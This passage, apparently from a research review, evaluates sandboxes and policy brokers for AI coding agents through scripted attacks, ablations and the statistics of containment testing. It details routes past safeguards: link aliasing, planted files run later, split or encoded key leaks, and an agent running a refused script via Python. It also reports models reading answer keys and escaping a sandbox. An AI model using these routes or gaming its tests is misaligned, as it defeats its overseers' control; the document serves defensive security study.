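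ZTAC shows the reviewer the real file instead of the name in the request. It ties each approval to the agent, the tool, the exact arguments and the resolved object. For version control, it also records the state of the repository, including staged changes. The broker recomputes all of this before it uses the approval, which expires after ten minutes and can be used only once.

*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) addresses related failures with a signed token that ties an approval to seven fields. When Wang replayed 118 recorded agent runs against it, the token stopped all the misuse that involved delegation. It also stopped an artificial case in which an approval from one session appeared in another. It did not address changed arguments or overly broad approvals. Commey tested a comparable version of his own system that checked every field of the request but ignored the file and repository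 state behind it. The redirected link and the added backdoor both succeeded because the request itself had not changed.

### The 74 attacks

Commey scripted his attacks instead of having a model devise them, because he was testing the enforcement and not whether a model would follow injected instructions. He judged each attack by its actual effect. For example, each secret was a unique string, and an attempt to leak it succeeded if the string appeared in a reply or in a test server's log.

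He compared five configurations. The first had no defence, and all 74 attacks succeeded against it. The second checked paths, commands and addresses against a list of permitted ones, and the third also ran commands in a sandbox modelled on those in current products. That sandbox let commands read any file and write only to the project and a temporary folder, but blocked network access. The fourth was ZTAC's broker without the cell, and the fifth was the full system. The table gives the number of successful attacks against the last four, with the number held for a reviewer in brackets.

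| Target of the attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | Broker alone | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| Files that other tools run later | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 (5) | 0 (5) |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Identity of the requester | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
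| Direct action without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 (1) |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **12 (13)** | **2 (14)** |

The allowlist did badly because it compared names. The command sandbox helped against programs that tried to write outside the project or use the network, but it did not protect secrets inside the project or restrict the agent's own process. The comparison is somewhat unfair to these two configurations because 11 of the attacks target signatures and approvals, which neither has. Even so, the allowlist with a command sandbox failed to stop 45 of the other 63 attacks.

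The ten direct attacks account for the whole difference between the broker alone and the full system. In these attacks, the agent's process never sent the broker a request for the harmful action. It read a login key, the broker's signing key and another agent's files. It changed the project without leaving a record, opened two kinds of network connection, started a command shell and sent a signal to the broker. It also forged its own approval and deleted part of the log. The broker's rules were the same in both configurations, but without the cell they stopped none of the ten attacks.

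With the cell in place, the kernel stopped nine direct attacks outright. It also stopped the agent from forging an approval, but Commey counted that attack as held because the agent's original request was still waiting for a reviewer.

The two attacks that succeeded against the full system each sent an access key to an approved address, one by encoding the key and the other by splitting it between two requests. Commey's system scans outgoing requests for known kinds of secret but does not track data, and he included both attacks to show the limits of scanning.

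### Which defences mattered

Commey also removed defences from the full system, one at a time or in overlapping pairs, and repeated the attacks.

| Defence removed | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Human approval | 18 |
| Path rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
| Deciding on the resolved file instead of the requested name | 5 |
| Authentication of requests | 3 |
| Strict matching of network destinations | 3 |
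| Protection against repeated requests | 2 |
| Scan of web addresses and headers for secrets | 2 |
| Binding of approvals to objects | 2 |
| The whole sandbox for started programs | 2 |
| Special checks on version-control commands | 1 |
| Both the program sandbox and the version-control checks | 5 |
| Opening files one folder at a time | 0 |
| Ban on starting further processes | 0 |
| Both file-opening method and process ban | 1 |

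Some of the small numbers are misleading. Without the sandbox for started programs, ZTAC refuses to run Python, so attacks that need Python fail. The two zeros are for defences that back each other up. An attack that swaps a folder during a read succeeded in all ten trials with both defences removed, and in none with either one in place.

Human approval mattered most, so the headline result is less automatic than it looks. Without the approval requirement, 13 of the 14 attacks held for approval succeeded, as did five attacks on the approvals themselves. Commey's reviewer did not respond to the held requests, so they stayed blocked. A real reviewer would have to refuse them, and Anthropic's users rarely refused its prompts. ZTAC does show the reviewer when a harmless-looking name points to the secret file. Commey did not study whether people notice this, or how accurate they remain after many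 prompts.

### Ten real incidents

Ten of the 74 attacks reproduce flaws that security researchers disclosed in coding agents in 2025 and 2026. Commey recreated the mechanism of each flaw in his own test environment and did not attack the products themselves.

| Kind of flaw | Incidents | Succeeded with allowlist | Succeeded with allowlist and command sandbox | Full ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An option makes a permitted command write files or run code | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 blocked |
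| The project's configuration makes version control run code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 blocked, 1 held |
| The agent leaves a file that another tool runs later | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 blocked, 2 held |
| A program connects to a privileged service on the same machine | 1 | 1 | 0 | Blocked |
| A project file is a link to a file elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 | Blocked |

The attack in the third row is the most worrying for products that sandbox only commands. The planted file runs after the agent's session with the developer's permissions, so the attack doesn't have to break the sandbox.

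### Eight flaws in the prototype

While he was writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that his existing tests had missed. He fixed them all before the final evaluation. Two were the approval attacks with the redirected link and the added backdoor. The others were:

- The broker checked a complete path and then opened it by name, so a leftover program could swap a folder for a link in between.
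- A program could create files in a harmless folder, then give the folder a name that made other tools execute its contents.
- The rules distinguished capital letters from small ones, although the Mac's file system did not. A new file with an unusual spelling matched no rule, but the editor still found it.
- A setting meant to disable an unsafe version-control feature broke an ordinary command instead.
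- The broker copied file names into the sandbox's rules without marking them as plain text, so a specially chosen file name could add a rule of its own.
- The broker held requests to read a hard link to the secret file, but a program it started could read the same link freely.

All but one of the eight, the broken command, were gaps between a name and an object, which is awkward for a design meant to close such gaps. Garfinkel had a similar experience with Janus. Commey reports that he kept finding new aliases as he extended his tests. Resolving names before deciding is therefore a sound principle, but an implementer has to apply it everywhere one part of a system passes a name to another, including places that seem internal.

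### The cost to ordinary work

In the tests of ordinary work, a simulated reviewer approved every request. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts. It failed to start a subprocess, create a virtual environment (a separate set of Python packages for one project) or let Python read the secret settings file. It completed four of seven longer workflows. Two of the failed workflows involved virtual environments and builds that start other programs, and the third used a form of commit that ZTAC doesn't support. The configurations without the broker completed everything.

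In these tests, adding the cell to the broker stopped ten attacks without preventing any further work. The restrictions on programs that the broker starts did prevent some work, and they could prevent much more in a project whose tests routinely launch a compiler or a local server.

Speed is less of a problem. A request that does nothing takes a median of 4.0 ms. Authentication takes about 3.6 ms of this, mostly to save a record that prevents someone from repeating the request after a restart. Resolving the name and applying the policy take 0.012 ms. The programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 ms longer with ZTAC than without it. But the broker handles one request at a time, so a long test run makes every other agent using it wait.

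### What each position gains

The results are encouraging for declared contracts, but enforcement has to meet strict requirements. A contract can still use file names, which people need in order to read it. The layer that enforces the contract must itself turn each name into an object and act on that object, and it must apply the same rules to any code it starts. A filter that approves a tool call and passes it on doesn't meet these requirements, however precise its rules are.

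Object capabilities would avoid some path lookups. ZTAC resolves a path for every request, whereas an agent that held a reference to an open file could keep using it without another lookup. Someone would still have to choose the first references correctly. For example, a view of the project that leaves out the secret file must also leave out its hard links. Capabilities also don't stop other tools from later running files that the agent creates. An agent with a legitimate reference to the project folder can create a file there, and the developer's editor may run it based on its name or contents, without checking the agent's references.

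The direct attacks are strong evidence that hostile code must have no route except through the check, but they do not show that the check must run on another machine. ZTAC's broker and cell share a kernel, and Commey did not try to break out of the sandbox, so the case for a virtual machine or Airlock's separate hardware depends on how likely such an escape is. Even with a separate machine, the agent's files could still be unsafe to run once the developer copied the project back.

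Commey acknowledges other gaps. If a tool runs a kind of file that no rule covers, ZTAC lets the agent write that file. No rule can cover an edited test that the developer will run anyway, so someone has to review the change. The protection against races depends on nothing outside ZTAC changing the project during a request, but a developer's editor might. Approvals for merges and some other version-control operations don't yet cover everything that could change. Commey tested ZTAC with scripted requests on one small Python project, not with a working agent on a large one.

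A practical version would have to let programs start other programs, since many builds depend on it. ZTAC would then need to be sure they had all stopped before handling the next request. Linux can guarantee this by keeping a program and its descendants in one controlled group. The process groups Commey considered can't, because a program can leave them. But on Linux he would restrict file access with Landlock, which can't exclude one secret file from a folder it otherwise allows. He suggests giving programs a view of the project without the protected files, or having a supervisor decide on individual requests, but he has not built either.

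## What containment tests can and cannot show

Commey counted the 14 attacks waiting for a reviewer as stopped, but a tester who assumed that reviewers approve everything would have counted them as successful. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) makes that assumption for a similar system. Both ways of counting are defensible, so a reader needs to know which one the tester chose, and several other choices matter as much.

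### What a test has to fix beforehand

The tester has to state what access the attacker starts with. An attacker who can only plant text must first persuade the model to act on it, so a low success rate may reflect a cautious model rather than a strong barrier. An attacker who already runs code in the sandbox tests the barrier directly. The tester also has to list the trusted parts, because the test doesn't cover attacks on them. Jing's attacker, for example, can issue any command, alter a file after its approval and reuse an old approval, but can't change the checking program, its policy or its log.

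A control run repeats the attacks with the protection switched off. If they still fail, the test doesn't show that the protection works. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) included such controls in its 2,500 runs of six coding harnesses on 23 tasks, all with the same model. Separate checks looked for harmful effects after each run. Blocking the network reduced the share of checks that found harm from 57.1% to 0.8%. Read-only mode reduced it from 8.3% to 0.8%, which is much weaker evidence because few checks found harm even without it.

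Containment tests should also measure useful work, since a program that does nothing is perfectly safe. One setting that Zhu and colleagues tested marks a project as untrusted. With it on, Gemini CLI refused to start in all 40 runs, so no attacks succeeded and no work was completed. In the other four harnesses that offered the setting, it reduced harmful effects from 75.8% to 50.4% without reducing useful work. Jing found the same problem within one system, where a programming error caused every request of two kinds to be rejected, but the summary figures showed only that the system had become stricter.

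The oracle, the procedure that decides from actual effects whether an attack succeeded, has to be out of the agent's reach. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that has to find a vulnerability, but instead takes control of the software that manages its container, reads the answers from the host and submits them without analysing any code. A compromised agent could use the same access to erase the evidence of its attack. Zhu and colleagues keep their oracles and verdicts outside the agent's workspace.

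An oracle that the agent cannot reach can still be wrong, as when Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three encoded leaks. People may also disagree about what counts as harm. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unauthorised changes by office agents, and three outside annotators checked its oracle's verdicts. The annotators reached a clear majority on 78 changes, and that majority agreed with the oracle on 72 of them. On some other changes they reached no clear majority.

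### An attempt, a refusal and a prevented effect

When a harness refuses an agent's call to run a forbidden program, it prevents the program's effects only if the agent can't run the program another way. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, planted text presented an unauthorised script as a required check. The harness, Qwen Code, refused to run the script, but the agent finished its legitimate tests and then ran it through the Python interpreter, which the rules allowed. All three harmful effects occurred. A test that counted refusals would have scored this run as a success for the defence.

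A model's written reply is even weaker evidence. *EvoRiskBench* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if records of the run confirm its effect, not if the agent merely agrees to it or tries it. *SafeClawBench* (Tian, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 600 attack cases and had another model judge whether each reply accepted the attack. It then ran matching cases with working tools in a sandbox. Of the 347 sandbox runs that caused harm, 291 matched a case in which the judge had decided that the model's reply did not accept the attack. The replies and the sandbox runs came from separate calls to the model, so some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between answers.

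The opposite error is to credit a protection with stopping an attack that failed for other reasons. In *Beyond Guardrails*, Silva, Carvalho and Feitosa (2026) designed a small study to avoid both errors. They ran an OpenClaw agent with a small local model in NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, using NVIDIA's reference set-up, NemoClaw. They planted a file containing instructions for the agent to read a unique marker outside the project and send it to a local server.

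The researchers compared three configurations. The permissive one gave the agent all its tools. The restricted one hid some tools from the agent, including those for starting processes and using the web. The hardened one let only the administrator read the marker and blocked the tested network routes to the server. The researchers ran the agent ten times in each configuration and also tried the same operations directly, without the agent.

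| | Permissive | Restricted | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attempt read the marker | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Direct attempt reached the server | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Direct attempt started a process | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Agent tried to read the marker | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Agent obtained the marker | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Agent tried to use the network | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
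| Agent reached the server | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server received the exact marker | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Agent completed its legitimate task | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Removing tools from the agent's view did not make any of the three effects impossible. In the restricted configuration, the agent never reached the server, although direct attempts reached it every time. Silva and colleagues can't say whether the agent's five network attempts failed because the policy stopped them or because the model wrote faulty requests. The direct attempts are a better guide to what a fully compromised agent could do, because hostile code isn't limited to the tools the agent is shown. They are still an imperfect guide, since a direct attempt may run with different permissions from the agent's own process.

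The row for the exact marker shows why a control is necessary. The hardened configuration leaked nothing in ten runs, but neither did the permissive one, which had no protection against the leak. The two configurations did differ in other rows. The agent obtained the marker in six permissive runs and no hardened ones, and direct attempts to read the marker or reach the server succeeded only in the permissive configuration. When the researchers later ran the permissive configuration three more times, the server received the exact marker once.

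### Ninety-four payloads

Jing's system places a policy gate between an agent and a Windows computer. The gate allows an action, refuses it or asks a person. Jing tested it with 117 attacks that disguise a dangerous command, for example by giving a protected file an unusual path. Without protection, 98.3% of the commands would have gone through, which is a satisfactory baseline for comparison. The gate and its supporting checks reduced this to 30.8%, and adding the operating system's sandbox reduced it to 7.7%.

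The last figure came from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing therefore tested the real sandbox with 94 of the commands, or payloads, that the policy should block.

| What happened | Payloads | What it says about the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| A tool or the command shell refused | 57 | Something stopped the payload, though not always the sandbox |
| The approval step refused, because nobody was there to approve | 4 | Depends on there being no one to persuade |
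| The agent refused | 5 | Nothing |
| The payload could not run in the test set-up | 10 | Nothing |
| The payload ran without effect | 11 | Unclear |
| The result was inconclusive | 2 | Unclear |
| The payload ran and had an effect | 5 | A possible failure |

The failure rate depends on which of these rows it includes. Five failures in 94 payloads is 5.3%, but the 94 include payloads that never tested the sandbox. Jing excludes those, along with the payloads that ran without effect and the inconclusive ones, which leaves 57 + 4 + 5 = 66 payloads and a failure rate of 7.6%. If both inconclusive payloads had done harm, the rate would be seven of 68, or 10.3%.

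The numerator is just as debatable. Three of the five payloads deleted files inside the agent's own workspace, where the sandbox allows changes. In a fourth case, the agent had created temporary files that made the result unreliable. Only the fifth crossed the boundary, deleting a decoy file outside the workspace, on a different disk volume, with no sign of a refusal from the sandbox. Counting only escapes gives one of 66, or 1.5%. A measure of damage to the user would also include the three workspace deletions, because a developer can lose project files even when the sandbox works as designed.

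Jing then ran the payloads again without the sandbox or the approval step, leaving out six that might have damaged the live system. Of the remaining 88, 45 changed from refused to executed, and none changed the other way. If the protections made no difference, the probability of all 45 changes going in the same direction would be only 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, so the protections clearly blocked some payloads. But at least ten of the 61 payloads that the system had refused also failed to run without the protections. Jing removed the sandbox and the approval step together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

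The simulation's predicted failure rate of 7.7% is close to the real run's 7.6% mostly by coincidence, because the two figures describe different sets of payloads. On the 66 payloads that produced the real figure, the simulation gives 3.0%. Across all 94, it predicted that five payloads would do harm, but none of them was among the five that did. The simulation matched the real result in 84 of the 94 cases because most payloads did nothing in either. Predicting that no payload would ever have an effect would have been right 89 times. The simulation had assumed that a sandbox that blocks writing also blocks deletion, but the real escape was a deletion.

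Mistakes in a test often look like good security. In Jing's early runs, some payloads never reached the agent, one script never started, and the software counted certain words in the agent's prose as refusals. Each error produced a believable number. In the first control run, by contrast, two payloads reached the live system by a network path and deleted a protected file. Only a check for such changes after each case revealed this.

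### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If every attempt fails, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3 divided by the number of attempts. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%. After ten, the exact bound is 26%. Silva and colleagues use a slightly different method and report about 28% for the hardened configuration. Getting the bound below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

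The rule is valid for repeated runs of one scenario, provided that earlier runs don't affect later ones. *AgentCanary* (2026) resets its environment between single tasks for this reason. Repetition is informative when the outcome depends on a model, because the same model can respond differently each time. Jing asked three models, including GPT-6 Astra, to judge 150 actions five times each, at the setting that should minimise randomness. All five answers agreed for only 48.7% to 71.3% of the actions, depending on the model. A file permission gives the same result every time, so a thousand attempts at the same forbidden read count as one observation.

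Several checks on one run aren't independent. With the network blocked, five of the six harnesses that Zhu and colleagues tested each had no harmful effects in 40 checks. Those 40 checks came from only 20 runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful effects of at least 15% for each harness, rather than the 7.5% that 40 independent checks would give. The runs covered only two tasks, so the results set no bound for other tasks.

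The rule also doesn't apply to a list of hand-picked attacks. It holds only if the attempts are a random sample of the attacks a system will face, and nobody can draw such a sample. Tian and colleagues describe their 600 cases as a stress test, not an estimate of how common harm is. More importantly, a real attacker doesn't pick at random. Jing's escape was one payload in 66, but someone who knew about the gap between disk volumes could use it every time, with a success rate close to 100%.

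*Secure Agent Harness Execution*, from the security company CrowdStrike, reports that none of the company's attacking agents has escaped its sandbox so far. Putting an upper bound on the escape rate would require knowing how many attempts the agents made, how much those attempts differed, and how often the same agents escaped from a weaker sandbox.

### Scripts, models and people

| Attacker | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
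|---|---|---|
| Fixed scripts | Whether a known attack still works, and which layer stops it | Routes that the script's author did not think of |
| A model that planted text has misled | How often ordinary use ends in harm | Weaknesses that the model never tries to use |
| A model told to break out | New combinations of permitted steps, at low cost | Whatever exceeds its skill or persistence |
| People who adapt | Design errors, and ways to deceive reviewers | Whatever they lack the time or skill to find |

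Scripted attacks are best for comparing configurations, because the attack stays the same while the defence changes. They also don't depend on a model's cooperation, which is why Commey used them. Jing could not test five of 94 payloads because the agent refused to run them.

A model can find a route that nobody scripted, as the agent in Qwen Code did with the Python interpreter. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Its models have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and one recognised which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. A result from a weak model may therefore not hold for its successor. Zhu and colleagues used one model for all their harnesses, and Silva and colleagues used a locally run model, so neither study shows what a stronger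 model would do against the same settings. Marchand and colleagues' benchmark directly measures a model's ability to escape from a container.

Human attackers can change their approach as they learn how a system works. They can read its source code, spend a month on one parser, and return after each repair. They can also target the person who approves requests. Jing's sandbox refused an escalation request because nobody was there to answer it. A persuasive request might succeed when somebody is there, but Jing did not measure how often. Human attackers are also expensive, and two teams won't produce the same result, so a test that finds nothing may reflect the team as much as the system.

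### Why failure rates do not multiply

The share of attacks that gets past two layers depends on how much their misses overlap. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the layers fail independently, 10% when the same difficult attacks defeat both, and none when no attack defeats both. In general, when the layers miss shares a and b, the share that gets past both can be anything from max(0, a + b − 1) to min(a, b).

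CrowdStrike describes its own design as seven independent layers. If each layer missed one attack in ten, independence would let through one in ten million, but the same figures are compatible with one in ten. Layers that share a kernel, a configuration file or a designer's mistaken assumption will probably fail together. The right way to combine two layers is to measure the second on the attacks that pass the first. Jing's gate let through 36 of 117 attacks, and the simulated sandbox let through nine of those 36, so

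36/117 × 9/36 = 9/117 = 7.7%.

Adding a layer can make a system less safe. For example, Singh and Srinivasa's broker reopened a route to the network that their sandbox had closed.

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) gives a case where multiplying produces nearly the right number but is still misleading. Roy's coding agent works on a flow solver that includes confidential source files, which the compiler has to read but the agent must not. Roy listed 15 kinds of route by which the files' contents could reach the agent, and worked out which ones the harness's permission rules and its sandbox would block.

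| | Sandbox blocks the route | Sandbox does not |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules block the route | 2 | 1 |
| Permission rules do not | 7 | 5 |

The permission rules miss 12 of the 15 routes and the sandbox misses six. Multiplying these rates gives an expected overlap of 12/15 × 6/15 = 32%, or 4.8 routes, and the actual overlap is five. The 32% is a share of Roy's list, not the chance that an attack succeeds, because an attacker who works through the list will reach a route that both miss. These routes include the compiler in a mode that prints the file, a build recipe that reads it, and the copy in the project's version history. Roy tried only two of the 15 routes and derived the rest from the rules and the product's documentation. He 

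says the table doesn't measure how often an attack would be stopped.

### Scores for sandboxes

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project, rates 26 products in seven areas: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Each rating combines strength and granularity. Strength runs from 0 to 4: 0 means no protection, 1 means a restriction the agent can ignore, 2 means enforcement by software, 3 means enforcement by the kernel, and 4 means the thing to be attacked isn't there. Granularity runs from 0 to 3 and describes how finely the operator can set the control.

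The separate ratings help identify gaps that a single overall grade would hide. The cloud sandbox E2B scores 4.1 for isolation (strength 4, granularity 1) because it runs each agent in a small virtual machine. It scores only 1.1 for credentials because the agent can read them from its environment. According to the taxonomy, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials gives a false sense of security.

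When an operator combines products, the taxonomy takes the higher rating in each area. This assumes that the stronger protection covers every action, which it doesn't in Roy's deployment. The sandbox covers commands that the agent starts in a shell, but not the agent's own file-reading tool, its tool servers or the scripts that the harness runs for it. Because the kernel enforces the sandbox, the deployment might get a 3 for files even though five routes to the confidential files are still open.

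A rating is also reliable only if the protection works as documented. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, praises the taxonomy but notes that nearly all its scores come from documentation rather than testing. Zhu and colleagues' results show how far a protection's behavior can differ from its documentation. Restricting which paths an agent may use cut harmful effects from 40 of 40 checks to none in Codex CLI, and from 36 to none in gptme. In Claude Code, the setting they tested left the number at 39. The taxonomy includes a program that runs inside a sandbox to check whether it works as claimed, but its author labels the current version as awaiting community review.

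The scale's rule for data theft is also too generous. According to TechRadar, the taxonomy treats this threat as addressed if a product reaches strength 2 for files, network and credentials. An operator of the test-and-upload job could meet that standard and still lose a customer list through the approved upload, because none of the three ratings covers the contents of permitted messages.

TechRadar also points out that no rating covers what happens after containment fails, such as automatically replacing stolen credentials, and that the logging rating does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. The article tries to score the sandbox from which OpenAI's models escaped before breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It gives tentative ratings for only the network, credentials, control of actions and logging, because OpenAI had published too little about the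 rest. The network rating is a 2 because all traffic went through a single proxy and the models exploited an unknown flaw in it.

The consultancy VirtusLab has published a maturity matrix and says most teams aim for its fourth stage. That stage calls for hardware-isolated virtual machines, development environments that start within about ten seconds, and an assumption that agents will escape. The matrix may help a company plan its purchases, but a team could move up a stage without making an escape any harder.

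### A test that would discriminate better

A better test would run the same job, such as the test-and-upload job, under several designs, such as a contract checker, a capability system, a supervisor on a separate machine and a sandbox with coarse labels. The builders would first freeze their software and policies and publish the hashes, so that nobody could fix a flaw mid-test and report only the fixed version. Jing froze the attacks before evaluating any version of the system, which prevents a builder from dropping attacks that make the system look bad.

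People who had not worked on any of the designs would then attack them. They would start with the source code, the policies and the ability to run any code inside the sandbox. Each team would have the same stated budget, such as 80 hours of work and a fixed amount of spending on models. Teams would attack the designs in a random order, so that the same design did not always face attackers who had practised on the others. The organisers would publish every attempt, including those that failed to run.

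The organisers could also hide a few known flaws in copies of each system. Finding no other flaws would be some evidence that the sandbox is strong if the attackers found all the planted ones, but very little if they missed most of them. None of the studies described here did this, so a reader can't tell whether an attack failed because the sandbox was strong or because the attacker was weak.

Software outside the sandbox would check the outcome of each attempt. It would compare protected files before and after, and save everything the receiving servers got so that people could later search the uploads for encoded secrets. It would record refused calls separately from prevented effects. The tests would also include runs of the same job without an attacker and runs of the attacks without the protection.

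The main result would be the effort needed for the first success of each kind, rather than a percentage, which depends on how many variants of each attack the testers happened to write. An operator can see which protection to improve from a result such as "No team read the secret file within 80 hours, and two teams sent it through the approved upload within three."

Such a test would cost far more than a benchmark, so a developer could not repeat it for every release. Instead, the developer can turn each successful attack into a script to run after every change, and bring in new attackers when the design changes or much stronger models appear.
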